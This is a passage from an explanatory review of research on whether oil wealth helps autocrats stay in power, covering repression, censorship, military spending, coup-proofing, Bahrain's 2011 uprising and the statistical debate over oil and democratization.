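DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, studied state violations of personal integrity rights, which include killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. They argue that a government has less to lose from repression if it doesn't rely on its citizens for revenue, because jailing workers or frightening them into leaving does little to reduce its income.

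One study compared countries using several measures of oil and fuel income and several measures of abuse. States that relied on oil committed more abuse in every version of the test, so the result probably doesn't depend on one odd dataset. But it doesn't show that oil caused the abuse, since some oil states may have had brutal police before they had oil. Other research, on how dictatorships respond to mass threats, has found no effect of oil wealth on repression.

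The evidence on censorship is consistent with DeMeritt and Young's. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, argues that a free press can help a dictator learn which of his officials are lazy or corrupt, but also helps citizens organize against him. A dictator who relies on taxes needs competent officials, so he may accept that risk. One who relies on oil gains less from good administration and has more reason to close the newspapers. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin followed countries over time and found that the media were less free where there was more oil, especially in countries that weren't democracies. Ross cites this result, along with evidence that oil delays the creation of legislatures, among several findings that oil makes autocracies more autocratic.

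Repression doesn't seem to replace welfare. Eibl and Hertog repeated their comparison of threatened and unthreatened countries using a measure of killing, torture and similar abuses. After a threat appeared, repression rose in all four groups, with or without oil and whether the movement wanted to take over the state or secede. Threats therefore seem to increase repression, and oil affects whether welfare rises too.

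Budget data fit this account, though only some of the countries have usable figures. Spending on public order, which is mostly policing, rose fastest in oil states facing a center-seeking threat, but it fell slightly as a share of their total spending because the rest of the budget grew faster.

### Oil and military budgets

*Oil, Arms, and Corruption* (Perlo-Freeman 2015) reports that 20 countries spent more than 4% of GDP on their armed forces in 2014. Thirteen of them had oil, including the seven that spent the highest shares, such as Oman and Saudi Arabia. But 14 of the 20 were at war or had been recently, which could also explain their spending.

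*Oil and Conflict* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013) separates the effect of oil from some of these other influences. A country's politics may affect whether it drills, but finding oil depends partly on luck. Suppose two similar dictatorships each drill ten exploratory wells, and one finds a large field while the other finds nothing. If the one that found oil then spends more on its army, oil is a plausible reason. An earlier version of the study, which used data on more than 100 countries from 1930 to 2003, describes the oil records behind this comparison.

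Cotet and Tsui found that oil discoveries increased military spending in nondemocratic countries, but found little robust evidence that they led to political violence, even though oil gives rebels more to fight for. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggest that oil-rich dictatorships spend enough on their militaries to deter potential challengers.

*Natural Resources and Civil Conflict* offers some support for this. It repeats part of Cotet and Tsui's analysis and again finds no clear link between oil wealth and the outbreak of civil conflict in nondemocracies as a whole. Among nondemocracies with low military spending, however, greater oil wealth was associated with more outbreaks. Governments choose their own military budgets, so the low spenders may also have been vulnerable for other reasons.

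Not all of this military spending goes on internal control. Saudi Arabia has hostile neighbors, and fighter jets are of little use against a demonstration. Military spending also depends on the oil market. *The Effect of Crude Oil Price Changes on Civil Conflict Intensity* examined 67 states with conflicts between 1989 and 2019 and found that military spending was lower when average oil prices were low. A ruler who pays for security with oil money may therefore have the least security when he also has the least to spend on welfare.

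### Surviving a revolt

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also examined how long individual leaders lasted in office. They found that mass movements made nondemocratic leaders more likely to fall, but leaders with natural resource rents or foreign aid were less likely to face such movements and more likely to survive them.

Their method lets a leader's risk of losing office change over time, and differently under different institutions. This matters because a new dictator is vulnerable. His supporters don't yet know whom he will keep, and anyone who expects to be dropped has a reason to desert him first. Once he has settled on an inner circle, its members can expect to share the oil money for as long as he stays, and he becomes much harder to remove.

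Oil may also make it safer for a ruler to attack protesters. Violence can end protests, but it can also bring out more people, as it did in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, argue that oil-rich autocracies can better withstand domestic and foreign criticism of the violence. Protesters tend to go home, they argue, because they can see that the government can keep using force. Data on mass protests around the world between 1945 and 2006 supported the argument. But oil states may have had closer allies or better-organized police than poorer dictatorships, and either could help them end protests.

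### Why soldiers are a danger

Unless he has automated police and weapons, even an oil-rich ruler needs people to carry out repression, and they can refuse his orders or turn on him. In a newspaper essay written during the Arab uprisings, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observed that a dictator's loyalists do the "messy, unpleasant task" of repression only if he rewards them well. Eibl and Hertog write that a ruler might prefer welfare to repression partly because security forces could defect.

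An army that is strong enough to protect the ruler is usually strong enough to replace him, and oil makes his job more attractive. In a simple calculation, a general considering a coup expects to gain:

*p* × *R* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

*R* is the revenue he would control if he succeeded, *p* is his chance of success, and *D* is how much he would suffer if he failed. He stays loyal if the ruler pays him more than he could expect to gain from the attempt, given the risk of failure.

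Suppose *p* is 5% and *D* is 10. With revenue of 100, a coup is worth 5 − 9.5, or −4.5, to the general, so he stays loyal without extra pay. With revenue of 1,000, it is worth 50 − 9.5, or 40.5, so the ruler has to pay him more than 40 to keep him loyal. The ruler can easily afford this, but he could save most of the money by reducing the general's chance of success. If *p* fell to 1%, the coup would be worth only 0.1.

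The numbers are invented, but they may help to explain why Cotet and Tsui also found no correlation between oil wealth and coup attempts. Oil could make a coup more tempting and also pay for better defenses against one, with the two effects roughly canceling out. Oil could also have no effect on coups, which would produce the same lack of correlation.

### Pay, rival units, relatives and foreigners

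High pay is the simplest way to keep soldiers loyal, but a plotter can promise them the same oil money. Pay works better when soldiers doubt that the plotter would keep his promise, and the same doubt is why a dictator's inner circle tends to stay with him. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, a ruler who represses the public by closing newspapers and restricting travel also makes life worse for his own officers, so he has to compensate them privately. They then have even more to lose if he drops them.

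Another method is to divide the armed forces so that no commander can seize power alone. In Saudi Arabia, officers attempted coups in 1955 and 1969, and from 1962 others defected to Egypt. To protect itself, the kingdom built up a National Guard separate from the army, recruited it largely from loyal tribes, and for decades kept it under a different prince. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes similar arrangements in Iraq and Syria. A ruler who divides his forces has to pay for two armies, and they may not cooperate well if a foreign enemy invades.

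A ruler who puts relatives in command gets officers who would probably lose their positions if the family fell. In most Gulf monarchies, members of the ruling family have held the defense and interior ministries. But a relative can overthrow the ruler and keep the family in power, as Qaboos did in Oman. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang was a senior military officer under his uncle, whom he overthrew in 1979. Obiang then brought in Moroccan soldiers to guard himself.

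Foreign troops have fewer friends and relatives among protesters than local soldiers do, and usually no local following that could help them seize power. In 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates had hired a company set up by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, to form an 800-member battalion of foreign soldiers. Its possible tasks included putting down internal revolts. But foreigners may answer to another government or leave when the pay stops. The British officers who led much of Oman's army did nothing to save Sultan Said in 1970, because Britain supported the coup.

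Libya shows that oil money can't always buy loyalty. Muammar Gaddafi had plenty of it in February 2011, but soldiers in the east changed sides within days of the first protests. A better-equipped brigade under his son Khamis kept fighting for months, until rebels backed by NATO aircraft took the capital. Gaddafi had favored a few trusted units and neglected the regular army, which protected him from a coup but left him with fewer soldiers he could rely on in a revolt.

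### Rival autocrats and personal rule

When a dictatorship falls, another dictatorship often replaces it. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. It counts roughly 100 cases in which one autocratic regime gave way to another, and slightly fewer in which one gave way to democracy. The autocratic takeovers on its list include some in oil states, among them four in Iraq (1958, 1963, 1968 and 1979) and the 1969 coup that brought Gaddafi to power in Libya.

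They separated each country's average oil income from its yearly deviations from that average. When a country earned more from oil than usual, a rival autocratic group was less likely to take over. They estimate that doubling oil income would reduce the odds of such a takeover by about a fifth, lowering the yearly risk in an average dictatorship from about 2.4% to 1.9%. They found no similar reduction in the chance of a transition to democracy. Higher oil income also went with higher military spending, which they suggest may deter coups.

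As a check, the study used changes in oil reserves five years earlier to predict oil income, since a government can change its output more quickly than its reserves. The estimate was only slightly smaller but less certain, as chance alone would produce a result this large a little over 10% of the time. The study counts changes of regime rather than of ruler, so it excludes Qaboos's coup, which kept his family in power. This makes it weaker evidence on whether oil protects a ruler from his own relatives.

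A ruler who is safer from rivals may need his colleagues less. Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when the leader makes appointments and policy without having to satisfy a party, a military council or a ruling family. Such regimes rely more on natural resources than other dictatorships do, but this could be because personalist leaders avoid developing other industries for fear of making rivals powerful. *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (Fails 2019) tested whether oil income leads to personal rule, and found that increases in oil income were associated with later increases in personal rule.

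Oil money could let a leader buy support directly instead of building a party or council that might later restrain him. This would entrench him at the expense of the elite, since the ministers and generals around him may get richer but lose their ability to stop him.

Saudi Arabia's recent history only partly fits the pattern of rising oil income leading to personal rule. In 2017 the king made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince, replacing the son's cousin, who also ran the Interior Ministry. A few months later the king removed another of his son's cousins from command of the National Guard, the same day the authorities began detaining princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. Power that several branches of the family had shared for decades moved to one man. But this happened after a steep fall in oil prices that began in 2014.

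### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain's royal family, the Al Khalifa, is Sunni Muslim, while most of its citizens are Shia. The country has a long history of both protest and welfare. In 1956 a nationalist leader told the British that he could overthrow the government within 12 hours if they stood aside. By 1964 more than half of government spending went to health and education. Eibl and Hertog judge that broad welfare weakened revolutionary opposition in every Gulf monarchy except Bahrain.

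By 2011 Bahrain was much less oil-rich than Kuwait or Qatar. Most of its oil revenue came from Abu Safah, an offshore field that Saudi Arabia operates and whose revenue the two countries share.

On February 11, three days before the first planned demonstration, King Hamad announced a payment of 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) to every Bahraini family. Protesters still occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama. Their main demands were political, including an elected government. Before dawn on February 17, police attacked the camp, and four people died. The army then moved in and fired on marchers the next day.

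The government withdrew the troops on February 19, and the protesters came back in larger numbers. By many estimates, more than 100,000 people joined the biggest marches, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. The king released political prisoners and replaced several ministers. In March the government promised 20,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, and the other Gulf monarchies pledged $10 billion in aid over ten years.

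Crown Prince Salman also offered to share some power, proposing talks on March 13 about a parliament with full authority and a government that represented the will of the people. The opposition had been demanding firmer commitments before it would negotiate. The next day, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the Emirates entered the country. The king declared a state of emergency on March 15, and on March 16 Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout.

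The foreign troops mostly guarded important sites, which freed Bahrain's own forces to deal with the protesters. Those forces were overwhelmingly Sunni, had royal family members in top posts, and included many recruits from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen, and they did not split. Bahrain therefore combined most of the methods for keeping soldiers loyal, and it had help from a richer neighbor that feared similar protests among its own Shia population.

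A commission appointed by the king and led by the law professor Cherif Bassiouni linked 35 deaths to the unrest between mid-February and mid-April. Five of the dead were members of the security forces, and five were detainees who died under torture. The authorities arrested nearly 3,000 people under the emergency decree. More than 4,000 workers, many in government or partly state-owned companies, lost their jobs, though most later got them back. The monarchy survived, the crown prince's proposals came to nothing, and in 2016 a court dissolved al-Wefaq, the largest opposition group.

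Girod and colleagues cite Bahrain as a case where repression succeeded, but it is less clear how much oil had to do with it. Egypt's army also had generous funding and business interests, but it didn't save President Hosni Mubarak. Bahrain's soldiers had less in common with the protesters and more to fear from a change of government. Oil money helped pay them, but their background and the Saudi intervention may have mattered more. Bahrain's offers of cash and jobs didn't end the protests, probably because the protesters were asking for power.

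### Repression that leaves few traces

Some very rich oil states appear less repressive than Bahrain, with few protests and few deaths. One reason may be that their rulers face fewer campaigns to repress. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) links greater oil and gas revenue in autocracies to fewer new nonviolent campaigns.

Citizens may not protest because they are satisfied with what the ruler gives them, in which case he needs less force, or because they expect a harsh response. If such deterrence is common in oil states, studies that count arrests and killings will understate how much those governments rely on force.

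Suppose one ruler jails 100 of his 1,000 active opponents and another jails all ten of his. Most measures of repression would make the second look gentler because he has a tenth as many political prisoners, even though his opponents are ten times as likely to go to prison. Measures of press freedom partly avoid this problem, because censorship can be severe in a country where nobody protests.

The United Arab Emirates had no mass protests in 2011, but 133 people signed a petition that March asking for an elected parliament with real legislative powers. The authorities arrested several activists within weeks. In 2013 a court convicted 69 people, including some of the signatories, of plotting to overthrow the government, and sentenced many of them to ten years in prison.

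## Whether oil itself keeps autocrats in power

The families that rule the United Arab Emirates might have stayed in power without oil. Most of them were already ruling in the nineteenth century, and Jordan, a monarchy with hardly any oil, hasn't become a democracy either. Researchers have tested whether oil makes a difference by comparing countries around the world over many decades, and have argued about the results since 2001. They mostly disagree about whether oil makes an autocracy less likely to become a democracy. That is a narrower question than whether oil keeps a particular ruler in office, since dictators often lose power to other dictators.

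### A gap that opened around 1980

In 2001, Michael Ross published one of the first statistical studies linking oil to less democracy. In a 2012 book, he found that autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies from 1960 to 1979. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

Ross also plotted 104 countries that had been autocracies in 1960 or when they became independent. Countries that became democracies early and stayed that way, such as Portugal and the Dominican Republic, had little or no oil. By 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. Most of the oil-rich autocracies were in the Middle East and North Africa, but the group also included Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia.

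A pattern like this can mislead, because Portugal and Saudi Arabia differ in many ways besides oil. If Saudi Arabia's religious politics or its American alliance kept the monarchy in place, someone comparing it with Portugal would wrongly attribute the monarchy's survival to oil. Statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to separate the effect of oil from other lasting differences between countries by comparing each country with itself over time. Venezuela's geography and colonial history, for example, are the same in years when it earns a lot from oil and in years when it earns little, so they can't explain why its politics changed. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to study 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy tended to decline as resource income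 rose in only eight of them. It tended to increase in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harmful effect in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that the data for most of those two centuries contain no information about oil. Nobody produced any before about 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person a year (in 2007 dollars), compared with 49 in 2006.

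They also objected that nobody can measure oil's effect by studying only the countries that had it. Suppose the average democracy score of oil countries rises from 30 to 40 out of 100, while that of other countries rises from 35 to 65. The oil countries' gain of 10 points looks like evidence against a curse if viewed alone, but they would have gained 30 if they had kept pace with the others. The real scores followed a similar pattern after the mid-1970s, when both groups improved but the oil countries fell further behind. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil countries with their neighbors in some tests, but those tests looked at changes from year to year, which may not reveal oil's effect.

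### The nationalizations of the 1970s

Andersen and Ross think the gap opened when it did because governments hadn't received most of the oil money before then. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies nicknamed the Seven Sisters, including the forerunners of Exxon, Chevron and BP, controlled most production outside the West. They also controlled shipping and marketing, and kept most of the rent through favorable contracts and by setting the prices at which their subsidiaries sold oil to one another.

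Then demand began to outpace new discoveries, and the exporting countries started to act together through OPEC. Almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the foreign companies' assets, and the seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Mahdavi (2014) counts only 45 nationalizations of oil industries since the 1930s. By 1980, according to *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s*, national oil companies were producing and marketing well over half of the crude oil for sale on world markets.

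Governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite. On a barrel that earned $60 in profit, the government's income would have risen from $30 to almost $59 without any change in the price. The price also jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79. Many rulers could now use a state oil company to hand out favors and to hide what they were doing.

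Andersen and Ross calculated how likely countries were to make a transition to democracy in any one year:

| Yearly oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| $100 or more | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| $500 or more | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, an autocracy with little oil would have a 53% chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, compared with 27% for one earning at least $100 per person from oil and 14% for one earning at least $500.

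After 1980, the rate of transition hardly changed in the broader group of oil countries but more than doubled everywhere else, which is the main reason the gap opened. Andersen and Ross conclude that their new income allowed oil-rich autocrats to withstand a wave of democratization that brought down many others. But some oil countries may have been unaffected for reasons unrelated to oil. For instance, the collapse of Soviet power removed the main obstacle to democracy in Poland and Hungary but had no such effect in Saudi Arabia.

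To test for the break more formally, they let oil have one effect before a dividing year and another afterward:

change in democracy score = *a* × oil + *b* × oil × *L* + other factors

*L* is 0 up to the dividing year and 1 afterward, so the effect of oil is *a* in the early period and *a* + *b* in the later one. With 1984 as the dividing year, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person was associated with a five-year change in the score that was about 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. The effect was a third as large with 1980 as the dividing year, and too small to distinguish from zero with 1976.

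The existence of a break is therefore more certain than its size. Governments took control of their oil over different periods of five or ten years, so no single dividing year fits them all. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because they lacked reliable data on when each government gained control. Prices and ownership also changed at nearly the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

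### Steady wealth and a good year

Wright and colleagues found that oil protects dictatorships from rival autocrats. According to Ross's account of their study, they also found that higher oil wealth was associated with fewer transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007, but not between 1947 and 1979. They discovered that a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become a democracy.

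Some methods that compare a country with itself over time drop countries whose regime never changes, because there is no change to compare. But if oil keeps autocrats in power, its effect should be strongest in those countries.

A steady level of oil income and a change in that income can have different effects. The break around 1980 may therefore be consistent with the finding by Wright and colleagues that an unusually good year for oil doesn't make a transition to democracy less likely.

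Suppose one autocracy earns $5,000 per person from oil every year and has a 1% yearly chance of becoming a democracy. Another has no oil and a 4% chance. A rise in the oil price then lifts the first country's oil income to $6,000 per person for one year. Its ruler puts the extra money into a savings fund, and the chance stays at 1%. A researcher who looks only at that country will find that its chance of democratizing didn't change when oil income rose, while one who compares the two countries will find that the one without oil is four times as likely to democratize.

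There are good reasons to expect real countries to behave like this. Most oil governments have savings funds that smooth their spending, and they tend to borrow heavily when prices fall. Ross suggests that an autocrat may need several years of high revenue to build lasting ways of distributing it. Other studies in his review find that resource dependence has a modest effect on the survival of autocracies in the short run and a large one in the long run.

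The evidence on falling oil income seems to fit too. Baehr found no broad political opening after oil prices collapsed in 2014, while Andersen, Hamang and Ross linked declining oil production to more democratic governments.

The distinction doesn't prove that the resource curse exists, however. The two countries in the example might also differ in religion, or in whether a foreign power protects the ruler. If one of those differences explained the whole gap between 1% and 4%, oil would have no effect, but both researchers would still get the same results. Studying levels of wealth means comparing countries, which brings back the omitted variables that Haber and Menaldo were trying to remove.

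### Averaging the studies

Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies. Ross reports that it found a negative effect of oil on democracy that was robust and not trivially small. Another team tested many combinations of explanatory factors to see which stayed linked to a country's type of government regardless of which others were included. Dependence on oil was one of the few that did.

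This is good evidence that the link doesn't come from one researcher's choice of method. But the 246 estimates are far from independent, because most such studies use much the same countries and decades. If they all compare the Gulf monarchies with countries that differ from them in some important, unmeasured way, averaging the estimates won't remove the resulting error.

Averages can also hide an indirect benefit, since oil makes many countries richer and richer countries are more likely to be democratic. Herb argued in 2005 that this benefit could cancel out oil's direct harm to democracy. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad later estimated both effects with a different method and found the direct harm was larger, so oil reduced democracy overall.

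### The price shock and the rocks

A better test would use differences in oil income unrelated to a country's politics. The 1973 oil embargo created such differences by suddenly raising the value of oil that some countries had hardly begun to exploit. In *Refining the Oil Curse* (2014), Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave applied synthetic control to the countries that came to rely on this income. They found little evidence that the income systematically prevented democratization, and in some countries it seemed to help.

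The method is well suited to showing how oil's effect varies from one country to another. But its results depend on how suitable the comparison countries are, and the price shock affected them too, since those that imported oil had to pay much more for it. The study is also weak evidence about places such as Kuwait, which already lived on oil in 1973. Smith's 2013 study used the same method but found less democracy, on average, in countries that became resource-rich after 1950. The two studies used different countries and starting dates, which evidently affected the results.

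Oil forms when heat and pressure transform organic matter buried in sedimentary basins, areas where the earth's crust has sunk and filled with sediment. In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, Cassidy (2015) measured how much territory each country had, relative to its population, over a type of basin that forms where two continents collide. Geology determines where these basins lie, so bad government can't be the reason a country has one.

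Cassidy first predicted each country's oil production between 1966 and 2008 from its basins, then tested whether countries with higher predicted production were less democratic. Neither a dictator who pumps oil unusually fast nor an oil company that avoids dictatorships affects the prediction.

Cassidy found that doubling a country's oil production lowered its 2008 democracy score by a little under 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation, or roughly 70 times as much oil per person, lowered it by 0.16, about the difference between Kenya and the United States that year. So even a very large difference in oil had a fairly moderate effect on the average country.

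A simple comparison that ignored the basins gave a smaller effect, probably because companies prefer to drill in well-governed countries. Cassidy cites research on places where oil may lie beneath a national border, which found 95% more exploratory drilling on the side with better institutions. If drilling is more common in democracies, simple comparisons make oil look less harmful to democracy than it is. That would also weaken the skeptics' suggestion that bad government might lead to more oil production, rather than the other way around.

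The basins also have a weakness. Some of the largest lie around the Persian Gulf, next to Iran's Zagros Mountains, and countries with more of this basin type had larger Muslim populations in 1950. When Cassidy adjusted for this, oil's estimated effect on democracy shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Cassidy also compared countries only within four very large regions, one of which was all of Asia, so the study may partly be measuring the difference between the Middle East and the rest of Asia, whatever its cause. The simple comparison still showed a significant link after the adjustment, and Cassidy regards this as enough to conclude that oil impedes democracy.

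Cassidy tested whether the basins were associated with less democracy before oil was important, and found no such link before 1940. This is only partly reassuring, because the link appears in 1940, when by Cassidy's count just three countries produced a significant amount of oil. Three countries can hardly account for a pattern across the whole sample, and the nationalizations were still 30 years away, so something else about the countries over these basins may already have been making them less democratic.

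### States that exist because of oil

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argue that if oil prevents democracy at all, it does so overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They found that outcomes in other regions varied widely after the early 1980s. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy, then stalled or went backward. In Southeast Asia, Indonesia became a democracy while other oil producers remained dictatorships.

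Smith and Waldner also argue that the small Gulf states distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Before oil, much of the Arabian coast belonged to small sheikhdoms and sultanates under British protection. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and the Emirates had oil and became independent countries. The southern sultanates around Aden, which had no oil industry, became part of South Yemen in 1967. South Yemen soon turned into a Marxist one-party state.

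A dataset of countries therefore includes several tiny monarchies with oil but not those without it. If the southern sultanates had survived, they would probably have been autocracies too, and the oil monarchies would look much less unusual. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they no longer find evidence of a political resource curse.

Brunei may be a similar case outside Arabia. In 1963 its sultan decided not to join Malaysia, partly because of a disagreement over oil revenue, while neighboring Sarawak and North Borneo joined. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces Brunei's politics to the start of oil exploration under colonial rule. Its subtitle refers to "endogenous sovereignty", the idea that oil helped determine which territories became states.

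Correcting for survivorship has a drawback, because the small Gulf states are also among those with the most oil per person. If oil protects a regime only at something like Kuwait's level of income, the effect will be very hard to detect without Kuwait. The argument also concerns whether countries become democracies, which is a separate question from whether their rulers stay in power. The sultans of southern Arabia lost their thrones, while the ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar kept theirs. If oil is the reason those families still have countries to rule, it has kept autocrats in power, even if there would have been no democracy without it.

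### Copper, diamonds and who can collect the money

Oil and gas are the only resources that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy, according to Ross. If any natural wealth entrenched autocrats, copper and gold should do it too, but studies of other minerals are fewer and their results conflict. One study of African countries found that oil helped leaders stay in office and other minerals didn't.

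The contrast between two kinds of diamond may help explain this. Kimberlite diamonds lie in pipes of volcanic rock, and mining them takes heavy machinery, large investments and a license. A government can fence off the mine and tax its output. Alluvial diamonds lie in river gravel, where anyone with a shovel and a sieve can look for them, so they are easy to smuggle and hard to tax. During Sierra Leone's civil war in the 1990s, rebels used them to pay for weapons. Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen found that kimberlite diamonds, like oil, lengthen autocrats' time in office, while alluvial diamonds and some other minerals can shorten it.

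This suggests that the ruler's ability to collect the money matters more than the value of the oil in the ground. The nationalizations support this, since much of the oil income went to foreign companies before the 1970s. By this reasoning, an AI industry could make a country very rich without protecting its government, if the government couldn't tax or seize the profits. The profits might still entrench the people who did control them.

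Copper shows that ease of collection can't be the whole explanation. Wiens (2013) groups it with oil, gas and kimberlite diamonds as a resource concentrated in a few places and therefore hard to loot. A government should be able to control a copper mine about as easily as an oil field, yet researchers have not consistently linked copper to autocracy. Copper usually brings in much less money per person than oil, and miners can strike. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the differences between resources, but as of 2015 Ross knew of none that anyone had tested carefully.

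### How sure one can be

Since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have almost certainly become democracies less often than other autocracies. The pattern appears even in Haber and Menaldo's own data when the recent decades are separated from the earlier ones. But oil may not have caused it.

Oil probably helps keep autocrats in power. Rulers can spend oil money on welfare, police and soldiers, and oil's apparent effect coincides with the period when they gained control of that money. Oil companies also tend to favor well-governed countries, so autocracy is unlikely to have led to the oil production. Doubt remains mainly because the evidence weakens whenever researchers account for what is unusual about the Middle East. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is still no consensus on whether the resource curse exists, but they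 see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule.

It is less clear whether oil has much effect outside the Arabian Peninsula. Russia, Angola and Gabon suggest that it can, but Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu's 2026 study found that royalties helped incumbents in Brazilian towns with weak institutions, which also suggests that the effect depends on local conditions.

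The strongest claims, that oil makes democracy impossible or that one year of high prices protects a dictator, are poorly supported. But a ruler who controls a very large income for decades probably has better odds of keeping power than he would without it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much better, because almost all rulers with incomes that large have been Gulf monarchs.

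## What difference earlier institutions and ownership make

Norway is one of the world's most secure democracies, while Venezuela, which has far more oil, lost its democracy. A common explanation is that the effect of a windfall depends on how strong a country's courts, elections, civil service and audit offices are when the money arrives. Where these institutions are strong, the money goes into ordinary public spending and politics changes little, but where they are weak, whoever holds office can use the money to stay in power.

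Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) is the best-known argument that the effects of oil wealth depend on the institutions a country had before the money arrived. Karl studied Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, whose governments had little in common but reacted similarly to the oil booms of the 1970s. They spent heavily, let oil money replace taxes, and attracted businesses that lived off state favors. Karl argues that because oil money reached these countries while their modern states were still forming, handing it out became part of how officials governed. Norway, by contrast, had built its state long before it found oil.

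### Producing or grabbing

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), turned a similar idea into a model. Entrepreneurs can either run businesses or spend their time trying to get hold of resource rents, for example by bribing officials. The quality of institutions, *λ*, is the share of the rents that a producer gets relative to a grabber. If *λ* is 0, grabbers get everything, and if it is 1, grabbing brings no advantage. Some entrepreneurs will give up producing if *λ* is below:

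*λ\** = *R* / (*R* + *P*)

*R* is the total rent, and *P* is the total profit from production if everyone produces. Suppose *P* is 150 and a country's *λ* is 0.5. If *R* is 50, the threshold is 0.25, so everyone keeps producing. If *R* is 450, the threshold is 0.75, and some people turn to grabbing. The same institutions may therefore be good enough to keep everyone producing after a small windfall but not after a large one.

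Mehlum and colleagues tested the model on 87 countries' economic growth between 1965 and 1990. They scored the quality of institutions from 0 to 1, using ratings of corruption, the rule of law and similar matters. A country that scored 0.5 grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly if its resource exports were larger by 10% of national income. The harm disappeared at a score of 0.93, which only 15 countries exceeded.

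This evidence is about growth, and the ratings don't cover elections. Institutions that protect businesses from grabbing don't necessarily protect voters from their rulers. Singapore, for example, has long had honest administration while one party dominated its politics.

### Twelve countries after their discoveries peaked

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, used synthetic control to estimate how democracy changed in 12 developing countries after oil discoveries peaked and companies began to find less new oil. They started with 15 countries but dropped three that had no good match. They expected rulers to cling more tightly to what remained unless democratic institutions stopped them. Income need not fall when discoveries peak, since production can keep rising for years afterwards.

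Six countries ended up significantly less democratic than their comparison groups: Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Kazakhstan, Sudan and Vietnam. About 20 years after its peak, Cameroon averaged −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison group averaged 4.6. Brazil fell behind for about a decade and then caught up. Mexico and Tunisia showed no clear lasting change. Gabon did better than its comparison group, but Masi and Ricciuti attribute this to reforms that followed mass protests in 1990.

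India and Colombia, the only two countries that were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. This fits the idea that democratic institutions protect a country, but two countries are a very small sample, and India has little oil per person.

Some of the losses are also hard to blame on oil. Vietnam's discoveries peaked in 1975, the year the communist North won the war. Its comparison group was about a third Bulgaria and almost a third Mali, both of which became democracies in the early 1990s. Vietnam would probably have remained a one-party state even without oil. Brazil's comparison group was 83% Portugal, whose dictatorship fell in 1974. When Masi and Ricciuti left Portugal out, the estimated effect on Brazil became positive.

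### Reelection in Brazil's coastal towns

Towns within one country make a better test because they share the same national laws and politics. Under a 1997 law, a Brazilian town's royalties from offshore oil depend on its population, the world oil price, and where the wells lie in relation to lines drawn out to sea from its coast, none of which mayors control. Oil companies service the wells from one port city, so the oil affects other towns only through royalties. Brazil's oil output more than doubled between 1996 and 2012, and higher prices raised royalties further.

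Bhavnani and colleagues followed 939 coastal municipalities through four elections, from 2000 to 2012. They measured institutional strength by how much each municipality collected in 2000 from taxes on urban property, services and property sales, as a percentage of its GDP. Collecting these taxes requires competent officials, and governments that tax well tend to be more effective in other ways.

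Their estimate of how royalties affect a mayor's chance of reelection comes to:

change in chance = (0.0198 − 0.0089 × ln *t*) × change in ln(royalties)

Here *t* is local taxes as a percentage of GDP, and ln is the natural logarithm. If royalties double, the chance rises by about 1.4 percentage points in a town that collects 1% of GDP, and by about 0.5 points in one that collects 4%. The effect was statistically significant only in the roughly 60% of towns that collected less than about 4%.

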